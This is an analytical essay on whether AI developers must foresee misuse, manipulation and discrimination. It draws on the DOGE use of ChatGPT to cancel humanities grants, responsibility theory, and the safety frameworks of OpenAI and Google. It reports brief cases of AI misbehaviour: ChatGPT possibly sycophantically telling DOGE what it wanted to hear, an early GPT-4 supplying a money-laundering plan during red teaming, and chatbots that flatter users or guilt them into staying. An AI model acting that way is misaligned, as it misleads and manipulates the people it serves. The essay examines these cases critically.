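# AI developers' responsibility to foresee misuse, manipulation and discrimination

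## What it means to hold a developer responsible for foresight

An AI developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system. Lawmakers, courts and ethicists increasingly expect developers to work out, before release, how people will misuse a system and whether it will manipulate people or discriminate against them, and to act on what they find. People still disagree about how much a developer can foresee and what it owes when it fails to foresee a harm. General-purpose chatbots make this dispute harder to settle because they will answer almost any question, so developers have no short list of uses to check.

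In March 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the second Trump administration, put ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to a use that nobody had advertised. They used it to look for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency. According to Judge McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a DOGE employee, Justin Fox, pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), requesting a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He never defined DEI, and he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that planned an "inclusive" exhibit, for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for a history of how the plastics industry got city building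 codes rewritten. According to Fortune (2026), DOGE put 1,163 grants through the chatbot, which flagged 1,057, and 42 survived.

Two years earlier, OpenAI had cautioned in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that anyone using GPT-4 to help allocate opportunities or resources should first check carefully how it performs across different groups. OpenAI's usage policies at the time also prohibited "high risk government decision making", giving law enforcement, criminal justice and migration as examples. It is unclear whether cancelling a humanities fellowship falls under that ban. Whether OpenAI owed anything to the scholars who lost their money depends on which kind of responsibility is meant.

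### Before release and afterwards

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a developer's obligation to prevent or reduce a harm that has not happened yet. Backward-looking responsibility can mean that a developer has to explain what happened (accountability), deserves moral rebuke (blameworthiness), or has to compensate the people affected (liability).

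A company can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Aristotle accepted ignorance and compulsion as excuses, and a developer that could not have known about a danger can fairly claim ignorance. That excuse fails if finding out was part of the developer's job. The two kinds of responsibility are therefore connected, because a company that skipped a test it should have run cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know the result.

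The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that traditional accounts of responsibility focus on human agents whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences. Developers of AI models fit these accounts poorly. As Douglas and colleagues point out, they control the training data but cannot predict what the model will produce, so they have less control than developers of ordinary software. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when it seems right to hold someone responsible for a system's output but there is real doubt about whom. The gap is probably narrower than it sounds. A drug company also cannot predict which patients will react badly to a pill, but it can estimate how many will and is expected to do so.

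Someone can also do wrong without causing harm. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a reckless driver who hits no one. A developer that releases an untested model that happens to cause no harm has likewise failed in its forward-looking duty. Because there is nobody to compensate, such a failure will seldom reach a court.

Moral and legal responsibility also differ in other ways. The law may impose a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to others, and a claimant suing for negligence must show that the company breached it. Under strict product liability, a defect is enough, however careful the maker was. A developer can therefore be liable for harm it was not morally to blame for. Some blameworthy conduct also carries no liability because no statute or precedent covers it.

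### Four sources of harm

People who discuss what developers should foresee usually talk about "misuse", which covers only part of the ground.

Malicious use is the clearest case. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release, a practice called red teaming. An early version complied with a request for a step-by-step money-laundering plan, but the release version refused. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the testers also concluded that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor.

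Other people use a system outside its intended purpose without meaning any harm. McMahon mentions the lawyers whom courts have sanctioned for filing briefs with citations that AI had invented. Those lawyers presumably wanted real cases. OpenAI's 2023 policies prohibited using its models to offer legal advice, which shows that the company had thought of this kind of use, but forbidding it on a web page does little to stop it.

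Harm can also arise when everyone uses the system as its developer hoped. For example, GPT-4 performed worse for speakers of some languages, and some versions of it hedged when testers asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

Finally, some harms appear only across many users. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* raises the possibility that widely used AI systems will reinforce whole ideologies and worldviews and "lock them in". Homework help that leans slightly in one direction does little harm to one student, but if a hundred million students get the same lean, the range of opinions in a society may narrow. Nobody would notice this from reading a single conversation.

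The humanities grants case spans these categories. Sorting short texts is an ordinary use of a chatbot, and Fox did not need to trick ChatGPT into doing it. But the court later held that the purpose he used it for was unconstitutional.

### Manipulation and discrimination

Persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can weigh, while manipulation deceives them, exploits their weaknesses or bypasses their judgement. A chatbot persuades a smoker when it sets out the lung cancer figures, but it manipulates a lonely user when it tells him how hurt it will be if he logs off, even if he would be better off staying. Because the difference lies in the means, it is hard to measure. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites research in which political appeals by the older GPT-3 model were nearly as effective as appeals written by people. Such a finding shows how well the text worked, but not whether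 it worked by argument or by trickery.

Fraudsters who use a model to manipulate third parties are plainly misusing it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. But if the model itself flatters or clings to the person talking to it, no customer has broken a rule, and the cause is how the developer trained it. Social media is a precedent for this kind of problem, which arises even when everyone uses the product as intended. Douglas and colleagues describe platforms whose AI, tuned to keep users engaged, shows them more and more extreme material.

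Something similar may have happened with the grants. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests what DOGE was hoping to hear and had supplied reasons to match. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this sacrifices truth or the user's own interest. But her suspicion is a judge's conjecture, and the wording of the question could also explain the answers, since "relate at all" is broad enough to cover nearly anything. Running the same descriptions again with a proper definition of DEI would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters because OpenAI is partly responsible for sycophancy, while Fox is mostly responsible for a badly worded question.

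One form of discrimination is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The DOGE grant terminations are an example. ChatGPT classified a study of graphic narratives by Jewish women who had survived Nazi persecution as DEI. In Judge McMahon's reading, it apparently did so on both "Jewish" and "woman" grounds. DOGE adopted ChatGPT's classifications wholesale. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes her finding that DOGE "blatantly used" protected characteristics.

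Disparate impact does not require such a motive. It occurs when a rule or tool that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose DOGE had asked ChatGPT to pick out the worst-written descriptions, and the chatbot had marked down scholars who grew up speaking another language. Foreign-born scholars would have lost more grants even though nobody had mentioned national origin.

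Disparate treatment and disparate impact call for different kinds of foresight. An observer can often spot disparate treatment in an instruction or a stated reason, but disparate impact shows up only in aggregate numbers. If a hiring tool passes 50% of applicants from one group and 47% of equally qualified applicants from another, no rejected applicant can detect the disparity, yet for every 100,000 applicants from the second group, 3,000 fewer of them get an interview. Someone with access to the totals has to check them. Much manipulation and discrimination therefore comes from ordinary use or from the accumulation of many uses, and a developer that prepares only for malicious users will miss it.

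### Who knows what, and who controls it

Several parties may stand between a model and the person it affects. A model developer trains the model, and a product builder turns it into an application. A deployer, such as an employer screening applicants, uses the application, and an individual user types the request. The chain was short in the grants case because OpenAI had built both the model and the product. DOGE was the deployer, Fox was the user, and the scholars affected did not use the system.

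*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes seven such arrangements, drawing on an analysis by the Centre for European Policy Studies. A company that builds a system in-house has the most control and the clearest responsibility. Many customers instead use a model through an API, an interface that sends their queries to the developer's own machines. The developer then keeps a high level of control and can block forbidden uses by technical means as well as by contract, while the customer may lack the expertise to correct the model's errors. When a developer sells direct access to the model, or only the code, and the buyer trains the system on its own data, the developer knows much less about the resulting system and has much less control over it.

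Knowledge and control are thus rarely held by the same participant. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer knows what the model is for and whom it affects. A small change by one participant can have large effects further down the chain, so it is often hard to tell afterwards who caused the harm. Brown calls this the "many hands" problem. He wants participants to pass documentation of data and tests down the chain and to report faults back up it, much as users report software bugs.

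A developer also decides how much to learn about its customers. OpenAI once required businesses that built on its models to register their applications. According to its policy changelog, it dropped this requirement on 9 November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, and turned to automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI (2025) describes software that assesses text, images and audio in real time, backed by human reviewers. A company that hosts its own model can therefore see much of what its customers do with it, but it can miss misuse that its filters weren't designed to catch, such as a thousand polite questions about museum grants that look like office work.

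A rule about human oversight may not have helped either. The policies in force since November 2026 prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". Fox was involved in the process and called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but McMahon found no evidence that Fox or his colleague had meaningfully reviewed any of them.

### What "foreseeable" can mean

The word has at least three meanings, and people who argue about AI harms often slide between them.

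In some cases, the developer actually foresaw the harm, as a memo or a published report can prove. In others, a careful expert would have expected the harm from what was publicly known, whether or not the company did; the EU AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is close to this. In still others, nobody could have predicted the harm by reasoning alone, but a test would have revealed it.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* supplies both the first and the third. OpenAI wrote that its model might distribute opportunities unfairly, so it foresaw the danger in general but had not measured it. In the same sentence of the report, it acknowledged that its testing had focused on harms of representation (how the model portrays groups of people) rather than on allocation (who gets what).

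The second meaning depends on which expert is chosen, because different groups would find different things obvious. OpenAI conceded that its outside testers tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already thinking about.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends heavily on how it is described. In 2023 it was easy to predict that some official would one day use a chatbot to hand out public money badly, but not that a DOGE employee would sort humanities grants by an acronym he had not defined. A company's critics will prefer the broad description, and its lawyers the narrow one. A useful description falls between these and is specific enough to suggest a test. For example, a developer could predict that officials will ask for yes-or-no verdicts on applications, using a contested term.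 Testing this on a hundred sample applications would take an afternoon.

Each of the three meanings has problems as a standard. If developers were responsible only for what they actually foresaw, they would have a reason not to record risks, and OpenAI's candour would count against it. If they were responsible for everything that more testing might have revealed, they could never finish testing. A technology's effects are also hard to predict while its design is still easy to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

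### Four questions for any incident

Asking the same four questions about each incident or lawsuit makes them easier to compare: what could have been known before release, and by whom; what the developer did about it; what happened afterward; and who was held accountable, and by what standard.

For the humanities grants, OpenAI's warning and its untested allocation risk largely settle the first two. More than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, were then terminated in April 2025. Some recipients said they had already taken leave from their teaching jobs, as their grants required. Two weeks later, more than forty members of the US House of Representatives (2025) wrote that generative AI was not ready for high-risk decisions without proper vetting and oversight. They addressed the letter to the White House budget office and asked mostly about the government's use of the technology.

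In court, the government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon saw "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", since DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. In May 2026 she held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had lacked the authority to make them. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported that she also permanently barred the administration from terminating the grants. She applied constitutional law, which binds governments. OpenAI was not a defendant, and the court did not need to consider what the company should have tested.

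## The moral case for a duty to anticipate, and the objections to it

Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the moral case for a duty to anticipate depends on how much a developer can find out before release. The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known reason for pessimism about this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and are able to change the technology. These conditions seldom coincide, because "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

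Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Besides an adjustable design, control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article.

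Collingridge drew a more practical conclusion from his dilemma than the people who often cite it as a reason to give up on foresight. Since mistakes are inevitable, he wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that later writers tend to skip other parts of his advice, such as keeping several options open, moving in small steps, and preferring low fixed costs when nobody can say what a correction would cost. He also wanted outsiders to criticise the experts. In the 1930s, the leading authority on environmental lead was so influential that his findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

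By these standards, a chatbot is a very good technology in one way, because a company that hosts its own model can replace it overnight. No carmaker could do that with a million cars. But a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall the copies.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a developer must estimate how bad its mistakes are likely to be, and Collingridge denied that anyone can do this early on. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew to monitor it. Croy thinks some effects can be predicted better than others. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of the electric car much more accurately than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car.

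This seems right, and the chatbots of 2022 were more like the electric car, because their developers could study two decades of search engines and social media. Croy also quotes a forecast that turned out well. In 1979, Patrick Suppes expected that students would hold Socratic dialogues with a computer tutor by 2020 or shortly afterwards, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But Suppes was forecasting what the machine would do, and a duty to anticipate harm also requires some idea of how students will use it.

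### Why ignorance might create a duty

*Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, suggests that developers owe more care when they know less about the hazards of their technology. It compares new technologies with medical experiments on people. Because medical researchers do not know all the hazards either, they must tell their subjects about the known risks and the gaps in their knowledge, get the subjects' voluntary agreement, and have good grounds to expect a benefit. This comparison would count against a developer's plea that it is not at fault for whatever it cannot foresee.

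The comparison with a trial fails on consent, because trial participants volunteer and the scholars whose grants ChatGPT sorted did not. If anything, this strengthens the case for care, since the developer cannot point to their agreement. But delay withholds useful products from people who need them, and *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. A duty to anticipate therefore cannot require developers to test until they are certain.

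### Responsible innovation, applied to a maths tutor

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a framework for responsible innovation whose four dimensions are anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Suppose a company is building a chatbot that tutors teenagers in maths and remembers each pupil from week to week.

Anticipation means exploring what might happen, including unintended effects, without claiming to predict what will. The company would ask how pupils might get the tutor to do their homework, and how it will treat a pupil who writes poor English. It could also ask who would make money by misusing the tutor. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* observes that pornography, gambling and loan sharking have tended to be the first sectors to take up new technologies, so considering those sectors is a quick but rough way to start answering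 that question.

Reflexivity means that the company examines its own motives and assumptions. If the tutor sends a reminder every evening, for example, the company would ask whether it does so because daily practice helps or because investors like to see daily users. Genus and Stirling insist that this examination has to be public, not just private.

Inclusion means consulting pupils, parents and teachers. A teacher might notice within minutes that the tutor gives hints too early, which an engineer who was always good at maths might miss. This helps only while the company can still change the design, and critics complain that consultations often start after the important decisions have been made.

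Responsiveness is the ability to change course. If a trial shows that pupils do worse in exams after a term with the tutor, the company redesigns the tutor or postpones its release.

Most of the difficulty lies in this last dimension. A company could hold every workshop, write a thoughtful report, and still release the tutor on the date it had already picked. Genus and Stirling make a related complaint that the literature on responsible innovation pays too little attention to power and to who can hold innovators to account.

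### Lazar's defence of anticipatory ethics

Anticipatory ethics is a narrower project that tries to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design. Deborah Johnson wrote about it in 2011 in connection with software agents and accountability, aiming to find the points at which people can still intervene. Philip Brey wrote about it in *NanoEthics* in 2012. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends the approach for AI in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

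Lazar thinks anticipation is especially worthwhile under four conditions: the technology is advancing fast, little time may pass between a discovery and its use across society, the outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can influence those outcomes beforehand. He regards only the second as contentious for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that technologies usually take a long time to spread, which would leave time to wait and see. Lazar replies that PageRank, the research behind Google's search engine, took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, but by 2010 Facebook could bring new research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months.

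Both sides have a point, because developers can deliver a model faster than users come to depend on it. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around a new model. But a chatbot can start flattering people as soon as it is released, without any such reorganisation.

The fourth condition is the strongest reason to assign the duty to anticipate to developers in particular, because they can adjust how an AI system behaves. Lazar notes that ethicists can advise on whether to permit a medical treatment but cannot adjust its side effects.

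Lazar limits speculation to the "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. Within that range, he advises looking for hazards, which are features of a system that make a bad outcome more likely in a given setting, instead of predicting how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents can carry out long tasks without supervision, and developers are releasing them into an economy that large platform companies already dominate, so agents may well concentrate power further. Lazar presents this as one tendency among several and does not predict that it will prevail.

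He also suspects that much more powerful, "transformative" AI lies within the horizon, because it will probably resemble existing systems and come from the same companies, though he accepts that reasonable experts disagree. This disagreement matters little for manipulation and discrimination, since neither requires a more powerful system than today's.

### Four objections and how well he answers them

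Critics say that anyone who describes what powerful AI will do helps companies advertise it. Lazar answers that conditional claims, such as "if agents can do this, then that may follow", cannot plausibly add to the hype. But readers forget the "if", and a sales team will quote the rest. Even so, the critics' objection hardly affects a developer's own duty, because a company that checks whether its AI tutor marks down pupils with poor English is not advertising it.

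Other critics worry that talk of the future distracts from people whom AI is harming now. Lazar calls this worry "wrong on every level", partly because whether attention to one problem reduces attention to another is an empirical question. But if the question is empirical, he needs data to dismiss the worry. Public attention may be able to grow, but a safety team's time is limited. If the team spends a month testing for advice on bioweapons, it can't spend that month testing a hiring tool.

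Lazar takes the charge of technological determinism more seriously. This is the belief that one can work out a technology's effects on society from its internal properties alone. Some early writers about the internet assumed that recommendation algorithms would trap people in echo chambers because they could, but the effects turned out to be much more complicated. Lazar's best reply is that looking for hazards avoids this mistake, since a hazard depends on the setting and people can change the setting.

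The remaining difficulty is that people are bad at forecasting social change. Lazar agrees, and says that anticipatory ethics doesn't need all-things-considered predictions. But it still needs some prediction. A company could list two hundred hazards for an AI maths tutor in an afternoon, but if it can afford to test for only twenty, it must guess which are likely and serious, so Croy's objection to Collingridge applies again. Still, choosing twenty hazards takes much rougher estimates than forecasting the future of education, and the tests will correct some of the bad guesses.

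### Did early warnings reduce discriminatory AI?

Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works comes from machine learning systems that make decisions about people. Researchers warned that using these systems carelessly would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities. He writes that the harm so far has been less severe than readers of this research might have feared. He credits the researchers, who exposed the biases, proposed ways to reduce them, and argued against using systems that nobody could fix.

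This claim depends on what would have happened without the warnings, which Lazar does not estimate. Other explanations fit the same facts. Organisations may have automated their decisions more slowly than researchers expected. Many employers and lenders were already subject to discrimination law, and their lawyers may have urged caution because of that law rather than the warnings. Or the harm may be greater than it looks, because few outsiders see the totals that would reveal it, in which case the warnings did not work very well.

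Some of the research also came after the products. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, compared the accuracy of commercial software that classified people by gender. Such work is closer to the quick correction that Collingridge recommended than to foresight. Lazar himself says that researchers stepped in beforehand "or at least early".

A fair test would need to compare vendors whose biased error rates researchers had publicised with similar vendors whom researchers had left alone, to see whether the first group improved faster. The warnings probably had some effect, since engineers learned from them what to measure, but we don't know how much. Comparing predicted harms with recorded ones can't show this either, because harms that a warning prevented don't appear in the records.

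### Not knowing as a breach of duty

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers have duties specifically to their users. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over someone else's important interests when that person cannot adequately protect them, and must not put her own interests first. Lange thinks the developer of an AI assistant can become a fiduciary of the people who use it over weeks and months.

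Control over other people's interests is not enough for this, since employers have it too. It also requires an undertaking to act for the other person. Lange finds that undertaking in the assistant's design, because an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned invites people to rely on it, even if the terms of service disclaim any promise to act for them. The undertaking is stronger if the developer built the assistant for support or sensitive advice, if the assistant encourages people to disclose a lot, and if they are meant to keep coming back. An AI tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes for a year would probably qualify, but a tool for a single session would not.

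Four duties follow. The duty of loyalty forbids the developer to sacrifice users' interests to its own. Good faith limits the purposes for which it may change the system, and candour requires it to tell users about important changes. The duty of care bears most directly on foresight, because it includes a duty to investigate. A fiduciary who could find out something relevant and does not is in breach even if all her decisions turn out well. Lange writes that "the not-knowing is itself the violation". The moral duty therefore goes further than the legal duty of care in negligence, where a claimant must also show harm.

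The argument rests on developers being able to see patterns that individual users can't. A girl might ask the tutor to check her work every evening and, over four months, gradually stop attempting the problems herself. Each exchange looks helpful, and neither she nor her parents notice the change. The developer could notice it easily if thousands of pupils were drifting in the same way. Lange therefore wants developers to monitor their users as a group for slow drift as well as emergencies, and to write down in advance what they will do when they find a pattern. Reviewers with no commercial tie to the company should check the monitoring, and they should see the company's figures if it says that monitoring would cost too much.

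Lange admits that this obligation to know also gives the developer power over the user. To detect the girl's drift, the company has to analyse what children type. In Lange's view, a company may legitimately know less because it has built its system to protect privacy, but not because it has built the system to avoid finding out. This distinction depends on the company's reasons, which are hard to check. The same encryption can serve either purpose, and a well-advised company will cite privacy in its documents either way.

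The argument also leaves some people out. Lange sets aside open-weight models that people run on their own machines, where the original developer cannot see how they are used. People who are not users have no claim of their own. Lange allows developers to change a system to protect third parties, but the scholars in the grants case could not complain that OpenAI had breached a fiduciary duty to them, because they were never in the fiduciary relationship.

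Lina Khan and David Pozen raise broader objections to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries. They doubt that companies with a built-in conflict of interest can be loyal, or that anyone could enforce such duties at scale, and they fear that calling platforms fiduciaries would crowd out stronger rules. Lange responds by limiting the proposal to long-term use of AI assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation. This response addresses the concern about stronger rules better than the concern about the conflict of interest, which is just as real in a company with one product.

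### Developers, governments, deployers or users?

Even if somebody has to anticipate these harms, it need not be the developer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put the question to 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts rated only risks they knew about; 100 claimed expertise in unfair discrimination and 93 in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

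For each of 24 risks, the experts rated the responsibility of seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% equaled the median. Developers of general-purpose AI got a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and the experts reached consensus on most of these ratings. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable.

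These numbers are hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked for a single rating. A 5 might therefore mean that developers ought to act, or only that nobody else can. The panel was also unbalanced, with about 45% of its members at universities and 4% at leading AI companies, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. A survey also cannot settle a moral question, and Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as "largely normative". Still, the study shows that few specialists would leave the matter to users.

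Some of the experts thought governments had even more responsibility than companies. One good reason to think so is that a developer that slows down to test its product bears the whole cost and may lose customers to a less careful rival, while the benefit goes to everyone. Only governments can make all the rivals slow down. This is an argument for passing laws, but it does not excuse developers in the meantime, just as the lack of a speed limit does not excuse a driver from watching for children.

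The case for holding deployers responsible is stronger for some harms than for others. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe risks, such as AI-assisted weapons, anything a deployer or user does would come too late or do too little. That reasoning does not apply to hiring, where the employer knows what the job requires and can count who gets an interview. The developer can test the tool on sample applications before selling it but may never see how a particular employer's real applicants fared, so it makes sense to expect both the developer and the employer to test it.

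Someone who writes scam emails with a chatbot is to blame for the scam, and if developers had to answer for everything their users did, they would also refuse many harmless requests. Lange, who has a similar concern about paternalism, argues that a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is good for people may breach good faith, even if it is right. Blaming users is least convincing for manipulation, because people are much harder to manipulate when they can see it happening. And blame is not a fixed quantity, so the scammer's guilt does not reduce the developer's. But Saeri and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility can in practice create an "accountability sink", in which so many parties are responsible that none of them acts.

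### Reading risks from a company's incentives

In *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing*, O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) accept much of Collingridge's pessimism. But they think one class of risk is generally knowable in advance, namely the risks that arise when a company can profit from its AI in ways that are bad for society.

Their example is Amazon's search results. Shoppers had learned to trust the top of the page and kept clicking there after Amazon filled it with advertisements. On average, the most-clicked advertised products were 17% more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data and that it clearly marks advertisements as sponsored. The label may not help much if people click out of habit. The dispute over the data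 is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

The same reasoning applies to the maths tutor. If the company earns more when pupils spend longer with the tutor, it has a reason to keep them talking after they have understood the lesson. If schools pay according to how many pupils pass, it has a reason to neglect those who are sure to pass or sure to fail. Anyone who has read the contract can see this before release, without understanding the model. For Lange, a company whose earnings depend on engagement has a conflict of interest even before anyone is harmed. It must remove the conflict or keep it from influencing the design, and if it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

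Incentives show the direction of a risk but not its size or timing. O'Reilly and colleagues were also explaining what Amazon had already done, and it is always easier to call something predictable after it has happened. Their approach would be more convincing if someone wrote down forecasts about AI companies and checked them later.

It also misses harms from which nobody profits. Lange points out that training a model on human ratings tends to make it sycophantic, however the company earns its money, because people reward answers that agree with them. A tutor that marks down pupils with poor English earns its developer nothing extra. Incentives could explain why the company never looked for the problem, but to find it, somebody would have to give the tutor the same solution in good and bad English and compare the marks.

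## How laboratories have predicted and tested for manipulation, from GPT-2 to current safety frameworks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a one-sentence prompt for several fluent paragraphs, and declined to publish the full version. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing emails and abusive social media posts. Most of these misuses involve manipulating people. OpenAI wrote its predictions down before releasing the full model, so readers can check them against what happened.

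### GPT-2's staged release

According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. The sizes ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

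Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's outside partners, asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million one 6.72, and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest model. Relying on such comparisons regularly would be risky, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can reach any level of credibility through small increases.

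A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on material from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got it to produce propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not whether they would choose to.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by the largest GPT-2 model, but judged this rate too low to rely on the detector alone. If GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a forum, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human posts, it would catch 950 fake posts and flag 4,950 genuine ones.

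By the final release of GPT-2 in November 2019, OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone do so. It conceded that it could not know about every threat and that determined people could build a similar model themselves.

Some machine learning researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's danger for publicity and had kept the model from academics who wanted to study it. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington, who had built a fake news generator called Grover, argued for publishing strong generators because Grover itself was the best tool for detecting its text. Others favored caution. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, considered the ethics and decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, according to OpenAI's six-month follow-up. Staged release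 also depends on keeping unreleased versions secret. When Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked within 12 days.

OpenAI seems to have correctly predicted the kinds of misuse but expected them too soon. It thought misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent, but GPT-2 was neither reliable nor coherent. Nobody was held to account, since OpenAI had found no harm, and we can't tell whether the nine-month delay prevented any.

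### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

From 2023, developers began to replace one-off decisions like this with safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each risk from low to critical. A model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against "their natural interest", which no human persuader has come close to doing.

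On 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework now tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

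Manipulation probably failed to qualify mainly because of the severity requirement. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that tipped a close election would not directly kill anyone, and economists would struggle to estimate the damage in dollars.

OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well stop some propagandists. But when a company tracks a capability, it commits to testing for it before release and adding safeguards if a model crosses the threshold, whereas investigations of misuse start only after customers have the model.

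Some critics singled out this change, Fortune (2025) reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping persuasion altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. His complaint matters for persuasion too, because further training can make a model considerably more persuasive.

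OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework again, this time because of cybersecurity. In August, Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the rewrite followed signs that a new model, Astra, was nearing a critical threshold for hacking ability. Her *OpenAI preparedness team* covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still existed. In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement that had removed persuasion from it.

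### Google adds a threshold for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if, in conversations with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if severe harm could reasonably follow.

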